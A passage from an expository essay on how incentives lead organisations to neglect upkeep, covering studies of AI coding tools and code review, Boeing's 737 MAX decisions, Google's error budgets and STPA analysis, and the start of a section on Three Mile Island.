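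One Lima team took two weeks and spent $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how for eight years but thought they had no time for improvements. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, then sold it in 1998 for $215 million to a buyer that kept it running. The Lima figures come mainly from conference presentations about the programme and have no comparison group. The threat of closure may also have helped, since the employees who stayed had a strong reason to make the refinery worth buying.

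Both companies prepared managers for a temporary fall in output, which would otherwise have looked like proof that the programme was failing. A company can also set a rule that protects time for improvement, as Google does when it stops software releases after reliability falls.

### How software teams take on too much work

Software development teams can also lose capability. In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software development organisations whose capabilities diverged despite similar technology and surroundings. They used a simulation to explain the difference by what they call the adaptation trap. Well-meaning managers gradually adjust the workload to find the best level and end up overloading their staff.

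The overload happens because some of the work on a feature comes after its release. Suppose each feature takes ten days to build and another five to fix during the next release, once customers have reported its bugs. A team with 150 working days per release can sustain ten features. It has been shipping eight, which takes 80 days of building and 40 of fixing, so its manager sees 30 idle days and raises the number to 11. The next release takes 110 days of building and 40 days of fixing the previous eight features. This adds up to exactly 150, so the new workload looks ideal. One release later, the team has 11 features to fix and needs 165 days. If it tests less to save time, the following release will contain more bugs.

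An earlier conference paper by Rahmandad, *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, appears to describe the same two cases. Both were customer-service products at a company with more than 16,000 employees. One began well but ran into delays and quality problems, while the other's releases came out on time and with few faults. Rahmandad based the model on 70 interviews from three months of fieldwork and 20 later ones. He writes that every release builds on the code of earlier ones, so technical debt carries over.

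The adaptation trap can occur even when nobody favours output over maintenance, so it is harder to fix by changing bonuses. The manager in the example would benefit more from an estimate of how much repair work each feature will cause later. The evidence that real managers make this mistake comes from only two cases and a simulation built to fit them.

### Projects that adopted an AI coding tool

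Researchers can also test the capability trap with AI coding tools, because the tools raise output quickly and the condition of the code can be measured afterwards. If programmers use them to produce features faster while neglecting upkeep, output should jump at first, then the gain should fade as the code becomes harder to work with.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this pattern in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. They found 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that did not, and compared how the two groups changed up to August 2025.

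In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The code's complexity, a score for how hard it is to follow, rose by an average of 42%, and warnings from a program that scans for likely faults rose by 30%. Both increases persisted. Projects whose complexity rose in one month also tended to add less code in the next.

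This looks much like the capability trap, but He and colleagues don't think the trap explains the whole result. They estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the boost from Cursor. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Much of the deterioration also came from having more code. In a model that adjusted for code size and earlier trends, adopters' code was about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects.

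The finding on complexity also depends on the statistical method. A second method gave an increase of 26%, and a third gave a fall of 4% that was not statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that the third method lacked the power to detect an effect, because it estimates each month's adopters separately. But its margin of error extends only to an increase of about 20%, well short of 42%, so low power is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rise in complexity is less certain than the brief jump in output, which all three methods found. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the tools they used are now old.

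### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), also led by Hao He, studied a software company whose output kept rising. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

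Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times, after allowing for month-to-month changes that affected everybody. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The gain grew as developers used the tools for longer. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

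The researchers found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Overall, bug fixes per developer grew faster than features (2.6 times against 2.1), but it is unclear from the data whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

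Code review changed much more. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Human review is a form of upkeep because it finds defects and spreads knowledge of the code among staff. The company reviewed a smaller share of pull requests this way to keep up with output, as the shortcuts loop would predict, but it also added a substitute whose quality is still uncertain.

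This company's gain may have lasted when the Cursor projects' did not because its developers were employees with a target, had unlimited access to the tools, and later had much better AI models. Ten months of rising output is good evidence against the rapid decline that He found in the open-source projects, but it can't exclude slower decay. In the factory crew example, output took 44 weeks to fall back to its old level. The researchers didn't measure complexity at the company and write that they "cannot rule out quality costs". The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The older repositories may have gained less because accumulated complexity limits what AI tools can do, or because they used less modern technology.

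AI-written code also gets human review less often in the public repositories of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Developers may also review their internal code differently.

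At the company with the doubling target, the count of merged pull requests measured the extra output but not the loss of human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output. A target only for the number of changes reviewed would be easy to meet by approving them without comment, and about half the company's pull requests already received such an approval.

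## Commercial pressure and missing warnings in Boeing's 737 MAX

The factories and software teams that postponed upkeep mostly damaged their own output, but Boeing's efforts to save time and money on the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The airliner entered service in May 2017. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 on board.

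Much of the evidence on Boeing's motives comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This objection applies more to the staff's judgements than to their facts, because they relied heavily on Boeing's own emails and minutes.

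### How MCAS worked and failed

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737. A 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount them higher and further forward on the wings, which changed how the aeroplane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack, and if it grows too large, the wing loses lift. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

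The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up. Two switches cut the electric power that MCAS used to move the stabiliser, so the pilots could control the aeroplane, but only if they worked out quickly what was happening.

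Shortly before the Lion Air aircraft's second-last flight, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that a repair company had miscalibrated. MCAS activated on that flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew didn't know what had saved the previous flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, a sensor began giving false readings after take-off and MCAS activated four times.

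Boeing had evidence that pilots might not react in time to an unwanted MCAS activation. In a November 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one and called the result "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 contained the finding, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that no rule required it to give the FAA these documents.

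In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign, though it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the request with the redesign's approval. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. One of the two managers, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told investigators that he had relied on his engineers' advice and had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

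Some of those engineers had seen the danger. In 2015 an authorised representative, a Boeing employee with permission to check designs on the FAA's behalf, asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised the problem of faulty readings, but colleagues discounted the concern and the representative did not take it to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

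### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told staff that the company would probably build a new small aeroplane rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that developing it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

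Airlines that already flew the older 737 would save money if their pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, and Boeing made avoiding those sessions a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made a profit of $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of it.

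The training objective also affected the aircraft. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The same year an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the speed independently so that pilots can compare it with the measured speed. Managers refused because of the cost and because the indicator might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The training objective discouraged observability in particular, since pilots may have to learn any new display. These two decisions are the best evidence of a commercial motive, because Boeing's staff wrote down their reasons.

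In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award the next month for helping to develop it. When foreign airlines asked about simulators in 2017, the chief technical pilot argued against them and persuaded one carrier to drop the idea. He told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

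Senior managers also kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said that it reminded staff of the schedule but that he also wanted them to be thorough. After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company rewarded what it could measure, in this case a flight date and a training requirement.

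### An alert that worked on one aircraft in five

Boeing had intended every MAX to have an "AOA disagree" alert, which would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert would have shown pilots that they had a sensor problem, though not which sensor was wrong or what MCAS was doing.

The software from Boeing's supplier, Collins Aerospace, activated the alert only if the airline had bought a separate angle-of-attack display. About one-fifth of buyers had done so, according to Aviation Today (2019). The alert did not work on the other aircraft, including both that crashed.

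| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Boeing tests and approves the software without noticing the fault |
| August 2017 | Boeing reports the fault to its supplier, then plans to correct it in 2020 |
| August 2018 | Boeing gives Lion Air a manual that describes the alert as if it worked |
| October 2018 | Lion Air 610 crashes; by now Boeing has delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert |
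| November 2018 | Boeing tells the FAA about the fault |
| December 2018 | A Boeing safety board again decides that the fault is not a safety issue |

Boeing postponed the correction because its experts judged that the missing alert did not affect safety. It planned to include the change in a software update that would accompany a larger model, the MAX 10, and an authorised representative agreed. Waiting presumably spared Boeing the expense of a separate update. But telling airlines would have cost very little, and Boeing had already drafted a notice to them but never sent it. Collins wrongly believed that Boeing had informed its customers.

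In a May 2019 statement, which Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* reproduces, Boeing maintained that the alert gave "supplemental information only" and that pilots' procedures relied on other instruments. The FAA also considered the fault "low risk", City AM's *Boeing says it knew about aircraft issue with 737 Max jets* reported. But the regulator added that Boeing could have reduced confusion by telling airlines earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Faulty Alert on 737 Max* (2019). Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, wrote in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing still had to supply a working one because it was part of the design the FAA had approved.

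Boeing's defence is weaker for maintenance than for flying. Indonesian investigators found that, without the alert, the Lion Air crew could not document the sensor fault and mechanics lacked information that would have helped them identify it, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The captain of the second-to-last flight recorded other warnings, so he would probably have recorded this one too, giving mechanics good reason to check the newly fitted sensor.

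The alert might therefore have prevented the Lion Air crash. It would have been less likely to prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash, because that aircraft had no known fault before its last flight and its pilots would have had only minutes to respond.

Boeing's manual made matters worse because a Lion Air pilot who relied on it would have assumed that the sensors agreed whenever no alert appeared, much as a valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. A pilot who knew that the alert didn't work would have had no reason to assume this.

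### What Boeing paid and what others lost

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, and regulators had still not let the MAX fly again. A year later Boeing settled a US criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The Justice Department put the settlement at more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty. The settlement partly overlaps with the $19 billion, because Boeing had already included compensation for airlines in that figure.

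Others suffered losses that Boeing could not make up for. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight, told Congress that he had nightmares about their last moments. The $500 million fund comes to about $1.4 million for each person who died, although families could also sue. Airlines also lost money while their aircraft stood idle. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAX aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day. Boeing later compensated the airline.

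Boeing's cost of $19 billion was nearly 50 times the $391 million discount that it could have owed Southwest, at most, under the contract. Under the investment condition, paying that discount would have been worthwhile if it reduced the probability of such a loss by just over two percentage points. The Southwest clause understates the cost of simulator training, since other customers would have wanted concessions too and some might have bought from Airbus. If Boeing had given up $1 million on each of the 3,600 aircraft it had sold by the time the MAX was certified, the cost would have been $3.6 billion and the necessary reduction about 19 percentage points. Simulator training would also have helped only if it included an MCAS failure.

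Even 19 points looks small compared with the risk the FAA later calculated. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. Boeing's private share of the loss was large enough to justify a great deal of prevention. Its main mistake was to underestimate the probability of an accident, partly because managers dismissed or never received warnings that could have corrected them.

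The managers' incentives differed from the company's. Like the factory manager who moves on after a good quarter, both had changed jobs before the first crash. Teal left his post as chief project engineer in March 2017, and Leverkuhn left the programme in April 2018.

Boeing's large financial loss also depended on regulators grounding the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Boeing's share price rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 in early March 2019, so investors apparently did not expect the crash to be very costly for Boeing. Other countries, including China, grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. If regulators had let the MAX keep flying, Boeing would have avoided much of the $19 billion and its private share would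 have been considerably smaller.

### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It prohibits manufacturers from offering buyers rebates tied to pilot training before the FAA has decided what training a new aircraft needs, which rules out another clause like Southwest's. The Act also requires that assumptions about pilots' reactions, such as that they will respond within seconds, reflect what human-factors experts agree is realistic.

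The Act also protects engineers who report problems. It bars a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with employees who check designs for the FAA, and it extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff. These rules make it less risky to raise a concern, but an engineer who delays a profitable aircraft still has little to gain. Boeing could repeat its 2016 survey to find out whether its representatives feel less pressure.

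The most contested part of the Act concerned crew-alerting systems, which display faults and help pilots decide which warning to deal with first. These systems had been common in new designs since 1982, and the 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without one. The FAA had excused the MAX after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The Act prohibited the FAA from certifying further airliners without a modern system after 27 December 2022.

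As the deadline approached, the FAA had still not certified the smallest and largest models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Boeing lobbied for an exemption for months, according to AirInsight. Boeing argued that a different alerting system would confuse pilots, but the union representing American Airlines pilots rejected this and opposed the exemption, as Flying reported. Boeing's argument has some merit, because identical cockpits help pilots who switch between models. But Boeing could make the same argument against almost any improvement to one model until it is ready to change the whole family.

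Congress granted the exemption in December 2022 but required two other improvements across the MAX fleet. The first is a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data, which can help a computer identify the faulty sensor when the other two disagree. The second lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022) reports that Boeing's head of commercial aircraft supported the retrofit proposal. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* presents the upgrades as widely expected, so the law may have added little more than a deadline.

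Boeing had meanwhile changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In January 2020 the company recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had tried to avoid for most of the previous decade.

The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that airlines had ordered 1,555 of them, more than 30% of Boeing's outstanding MAX orders. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls it the first airliner certified "to the full extent" of the 2020 Act, though by then Congress had exempted it from the crew-alerting requirement. Boeing also recently regained the authority to certify individual aircraft as safe, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, so the FAA again relies more on Boeing's own staff.

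Congress counted the deadlines for the two fleet-wide improvements from the MAX 10's approval, so every delay to that model also gave airlines longer to fly their existing aircraft without them. The MAX 10 has now been approved, and new MAX aircraft need the improvements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Some existing aircraft may therefore fly without them until 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

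## Google's rule that stops releases when reliability falls

At Boeing, managers weighed safety work against the schedule case by case as the deadline approached. Google's software teams try to settle this tradeoff in advance by agreeing how much a service may fail over a few weeks. Once the service has used up that allowance, they stop releasing new features until it recovers.

The rule is Google's answer to a conflict between product developers, who write new features, and site reliability engineers, who run the service. Google judged developers largely on how fast they released code, and reliability engineers on how reliable the service was (Roth, 2015, *(Un)Reliability Budgets*). Every release carries some risk, and *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. Developers therefore wanted more releases and reliability engineers wanted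 fewer, and they disagreed about how long to test and how many users should receive a new version first. Each group also lacked information the other had, since developers knew how much testing they had done and reliability engineers knew how the service was behaving.

Google had already divided the work between developers and operators, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest when one task is easier to measure than another. But a release affects both speed and stability, so the two groups could still obstruct each other. In the interview *In Conversation*, Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president who coined the term "site reliability engineering", told Murphy that operators across the industry tend to respond by requiring developers to complete long checklists before the operators will support a product.

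### How the error budget works

An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before a rule stops new releases. Product managers choose a reliability target, for example that the service should work 99.9% of the time. The budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 40 minutes of failure in four weeks. A monitoring system measures the actual failures, and the team subtracts them from the budget. Developers may release what they like until the budget runs out, and after that only urgent repairs.

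| Reliability target | Failure allowed in four weeks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 67 hours |
| 99% | 6.7 hours |
| 99.9% | 40 minutes |
| 99.95% | 20 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes |

A team can also count requests instead of minutes. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 of them to fail.

Treynor Sloss argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any software. Users can't tell it from 99.999%, because so many other things between them and the service can fail, and a 100% target would leave no room for changes. Ideally, he would spend the whole error budget on the risks of launching new features.

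Suppose a faulty release makes every request fail, and the team takes 30 minutes to notice and withdraw it. If all users received the release at once, it uses 30 of the 40 minutes allowed. If only 1% of users received it, it uses 18 seconds. With monitoring good enough for the team to notice and withdraw the release within five minutes, even a full release would use only five minutes. Developers who want to release often therefore have their own reasons to support gradual releases, good monitoring and quick ways of undoing a change. These improve observability and controllability, and before the rule they mainly helped the reliability engineers.

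Google can measure reliability, so it doesn't need the weaker rewards for output that Holmstrom and Milgrom propose. It keeps the full reward for launching features but makes reliability a condition for earning it. The release freeze also interrupts the capability trap by giving staff time for repairs when a team under pressure would otherwise skip them.

Treynor Sloss had not expected the rule to make developers object to one another's risky releases. Several small teams often work on the same service and share its budget. A developer with a launch planned for next week doesn't want another team's poorly tested feature to use up the budget, so she asks their common manager to insist on more testing. Developers know more about one another's code than reliability engineers do, so they can better judge which release is risky.

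### What Google's published policy requires

Thurgood's policy is a template written for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team will "halt all changes and releases" except fixes for security problems and highest-priority faults. The halt lasts until the service is back within its target.

The team must work on reliability if its own code or procedures caused the overspend. It may continue developing features if "the outage was caused by a company-wide networking problem", if another team's service caused the outage and that team has frozen its own releases, if the failures affected only users outside the target, such as testers, or if the monitoring counted errors that affected nobody. These exceptions change only what the developers work on, and the policy still stops their releases even if the fault lay elsewhere.

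The policy also requires some action on serious failures that don't exhaust the budget. If a single incident uses more than 20% of it, or about eight minutes at a 99.9% target, the team must write an analysis of what happened and give top priority to at least one task that addresses the cause. If people disagree about the calculation or the required action, "the issue should be escalated to the CTO to make a decision". The chief technology officer may also want the new feature, but developers at least have to ask for an exception openly.

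Thurgood adds that the policy is not a punishment. This matters because staff who expect blame hide defects, as the engineers in the "liars' club" did.

### Handing back services and deleting code

A second incentive applies to services that are exhausting to run. Google's reliability engineers are free to move between teams. Treynor Sloss tells developers that if they build an operational disaster, the reliability engineers will leave, and once too few remain, the developers will have to run the service themselves. "It's a threat I use all the time," he says. In terms of the investment condition, the threat raises the developers' share of the loss from a bad design. Reliability engineers also examine a service before they agree to take it on.

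The threat depends on reliability engineers being scarce and having a choice. Treynor Sloss says demand for them has exceeded supply and Google promotes them at the same rate as other engineers. He expects each reliability team to spend at least half its time on development. If a team consistently spends less, Google redirects or dissolves it, so developers can't assume that operators will absorb any amount of extra work. The threat would not be credible in a company where operators have lower status and no right to refuse. Treynor Sloss doesn't mention how often Google has carried out the threat.

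*Simplicity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, describes every new line of code as to some extent a liability and advises engineers to delete unused code routinely. Its author recalls deleting thousands of lines as some of the most satisfying coding he ever did. Engineers often object that they may need the old code later, but they can restore it from version control, so a mistaken deletion is much easier to undo than the mistaken removal of a pipe. Leaving the code in place behind a disabled setting is riskier, and the chapter cites the trading firm Knight Capital as a painful example.

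This advice influences teams less than the error budget does because nothing happens automatically if they ignore it. Deleting code saves part of the budget only if the code would have caused a failure. Technical debt that slows every change but causes no outage doesn't use up any of the budget. The error budget therefore gives developers stronger reasons to improve monitoring and recovery than to simplify the service.

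### How well the rule works and who uses it

Treynor Sloss says that the error budget has "worked extremely well", but the people at Google who describe its success designed the system or work within it, and they don't compare similar services with and without the rule. Google also invested heavily in automation and backup capacity, which would have improved reliability anyway. Treynor Sloss says that services rarely exhaust their budgets, which could mean that the threat of a release freeze makes developers careful, or that the targets are easy to meet.

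Many other organisations set reliability targets. McCoy and Forsgren (2020) surveyed 572 professionals for *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, a collaboration between Google and the publisher O'Reilly, and found that 46% used such targets. Of those, 90% took some action after missing one. For most, this was an internal step without disciplinary consequences, which could be anything from a meeting to a freeze. McCoy and Forsgren do not report how many organisations had a written policy or had ever stopped releases under one.

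More recent surveys suggest that targets are now common but often have little influence on engineers' work. Grafana Labs' *The observability maturity curve* (2025) reports that 89% of 150 senior IT managers had targets, but only 39% used them to set engineering priorities. Dynatrace also puts the use of targets at 89%. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), which had 418 responses according to APMdigest, 24% said their team used targets or error budgets to detect or reduce slow performance. All three companies sell monitoring products, and they asked different people different questions, so the apparent rise from 46% to 89% may partly reflect who answered. None of these figures shows how many companies enforce a freeze.

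GitLab's published policy for its own staff, *Engineering Error Budgets*, sets a reliability target of 99.95% for its software-development platform, allowing each product group about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A group that exceeds this limit must commit to improving reliability, and its feature work becomes "secondary". If it exceeds the limit for three months in a row, the company may restrict its feature work further. This is milder than Google's template, because no release stops automatically. GitLab also grants temporary exceptions, including for "a significant business goal" that doesn't directly affect the platform's reliability. A product director and a senior infrastructure manager must both approve them.

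### When the target is too loose

The group that wants to release features also strongly influences how much failure is acceptable. Roth writes that a team struggling to get features out may decide to loosen its target. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the error budget from 40 minutes to 81, so a release freeze may end without anyone having repaired anything. Treynor Sloss, by contrast, tells developers who agreed to a target and then missed it, "You can't change your mind now."

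Loosening a reliability target can be sensible. GitLab gave one group a temporary target of 99.79%, or about 85 minutes of failure, so it could focus on long-term work to help the platform grow. That work might well improve reliability later, and a strict budget would have penalised it. GitLab also raised its threshold for a slow request to five seconds, because the earlier limit didn't suit every kind of request. But an outsider would find it hard to distinguish either change from a team simply making its target easier to meet.

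Some targets are too loose to restrain anyone. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, nearly 30% of respondents with targets said their strictest was 90% or lower, which allows a service to fail for almost three days in every four weeks. More than half did not review their targets regularly.

Customers can help to stop a company from setting its reliability target too low. GitLab's contracts refer to the platform's availability, so the company may lose money if availability falls short. McCoy and Forsgren recommend an internal target slightly stricter than the one in the contract. Customers have less influence when they can't easily leave. Treynor Sloss would choose the target by asking what users will be happy with, given what they pay and what alternatives they have. That leaves out people who never use the service but could be harmed if it fails.

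A service can also be too reliable. Google's Chubby, which helps other programs coordinate their work, failed so seldom that the owners of those programs came to depend on it completely. When it did fail, their services failed too. Google now switches Chubby off in any quarter when genuine failures haven't brought it below its reliability target. The planned outages give the owners a reason to remove dependencies they might not otherwise have noticed.

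### Changes that pile up during a freeze

A freeze stops releases, but developers may keep writing code. If they finish ten changes a week during a four-week freeze, 40 changes then reach users together. Anyone looking for the cause of a new fault must consider 40 changes instead of ten, and the changes may interact. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, have seen this at Google after planned freezes for events such as Black Friday, and they expect unusually many failures in the week after such a freeze. They advise managers to make clear that a freeze is time for reliability work. If developers use it that way, few features accumulate.

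The length of a freeze depends on the period over which the team counts failures. If the budget resets each calendar month, a service that exceeds it on the first day stays frozen for the whole month, while one that exceeds it on the 28th may be frozen for only a few days. Hilton and colleagues prefer a rolling period, in which each day's failures stop counting after 30 days. Even then, one outage that uses up the whole budget would stop releases for a month, which they concede may be unacceptable in practice.

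They therefore treat a freeze as a last resort and suggest milder measures. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could spend 50% until the service recovers. Product managers could also have a "silver bullet", which they could use on rare occasions to release one critical feature during a freeze, for instance before a major conference. Using it should require a written analysis of why it was necessary, so that the exception takes the managers some effort.

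A freeze can prolong an outage. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a set of training slides from MIT and Google (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), describes an engineer who tries to restore the previous version of a failing service. One reason the attempt may fail is that a freeze blocks all changes, including the one that would end the outage. Thurgood's exception for urgent faults should prevent this, but only if the software that enforces the freeze recognises it.

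### Losses that never show up in the budget

An error budget works best for failures that are frequent, small and easy to count. If a service promptly answers a request by sending one customer's private photographs to another, a monitor that counts failed requests will record a success. A fault that could destroy every customer's data also uses none of the budget until it destroys the data.

Treynor Sloss now makes a similar criticism himself. In the USENIX magazine article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets suited simple web services, but that Google's products now face losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data. The error budget for these losses is zero, so the team gets no warning before one happens, and by then a freeze is too late.

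Their main example is an outage in 2021. A Google program monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and cuts the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than it has. For one critical service, the program received a figure that was far too low and calculated a new allowance well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received notice that this one was pending, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. As with the missing alert on the 737 MAX, a safeguard that relied on human judgement failed because the people involved lacked information. An error budget would probably not have helped during those weeks, since the service still had all the capacity it needed.

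Google's response is a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who with Dulac and Marais disputed Perrow's pessimism. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the whole system, that could lead to them. They then draw each controller, what it controls, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. For every action they ask whether harm would follow if the controller

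- failed to take it when needed,
- took it when it was wrong or inadequate,
- took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

Finally, they look for ways each unsafe action could happen. The controller may decide badly or receive wrong feedback, its command may not arrive, or the system may not carry it out. In the 2021 case, the engineers had looked closely at how the program calculated new allowances, but much less closely at where its figures came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's engineers often understand feedback less well than control. Engineers use the method to look for faults in observability before those faults cause a loss, and the hazard in 2021 had lasted for weeks, long enough for someone to have corrected it.

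Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that such analyses, each taking a few engineer-weeks, have found hundreds of scenarios that could cause harm. Thomas and colleagues describe one that took 26 hours of engineers' time and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved for release. They believe this prevented a major outage for every user in a region. If preventing an outage takes so little time, it would be worthwhile even for a company that bore only a small share of the loss. But these claims come from people who use and teach the method. They haven't compared it with an ordinary design review of the same system, and nobody can know how many of the flaws would have caused an outage.

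Google is nevertheless giving the method a prominent place. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote the third chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to safety engineering and ask what engineers should do when a major outage occurs even though no single component has failed.

STPA provides information that the error budget lacks, but its findings don't trigger an automatic penalty. Thomas and colleagues mention that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage, so Google evidently knew about those flaws and did not correct them in time. Google makes larger repairs through its regular planning process, where flaws that have not yet harmed anyone compete with new features for engineers' time.

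## Nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up a joint body to inspect and grade all their plants, although they normally had little say in one another's business.

### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979 one of the plant's two reactors lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its cooling circuit. The coolant expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Coolant escaped for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was shut, and part of the core melted.

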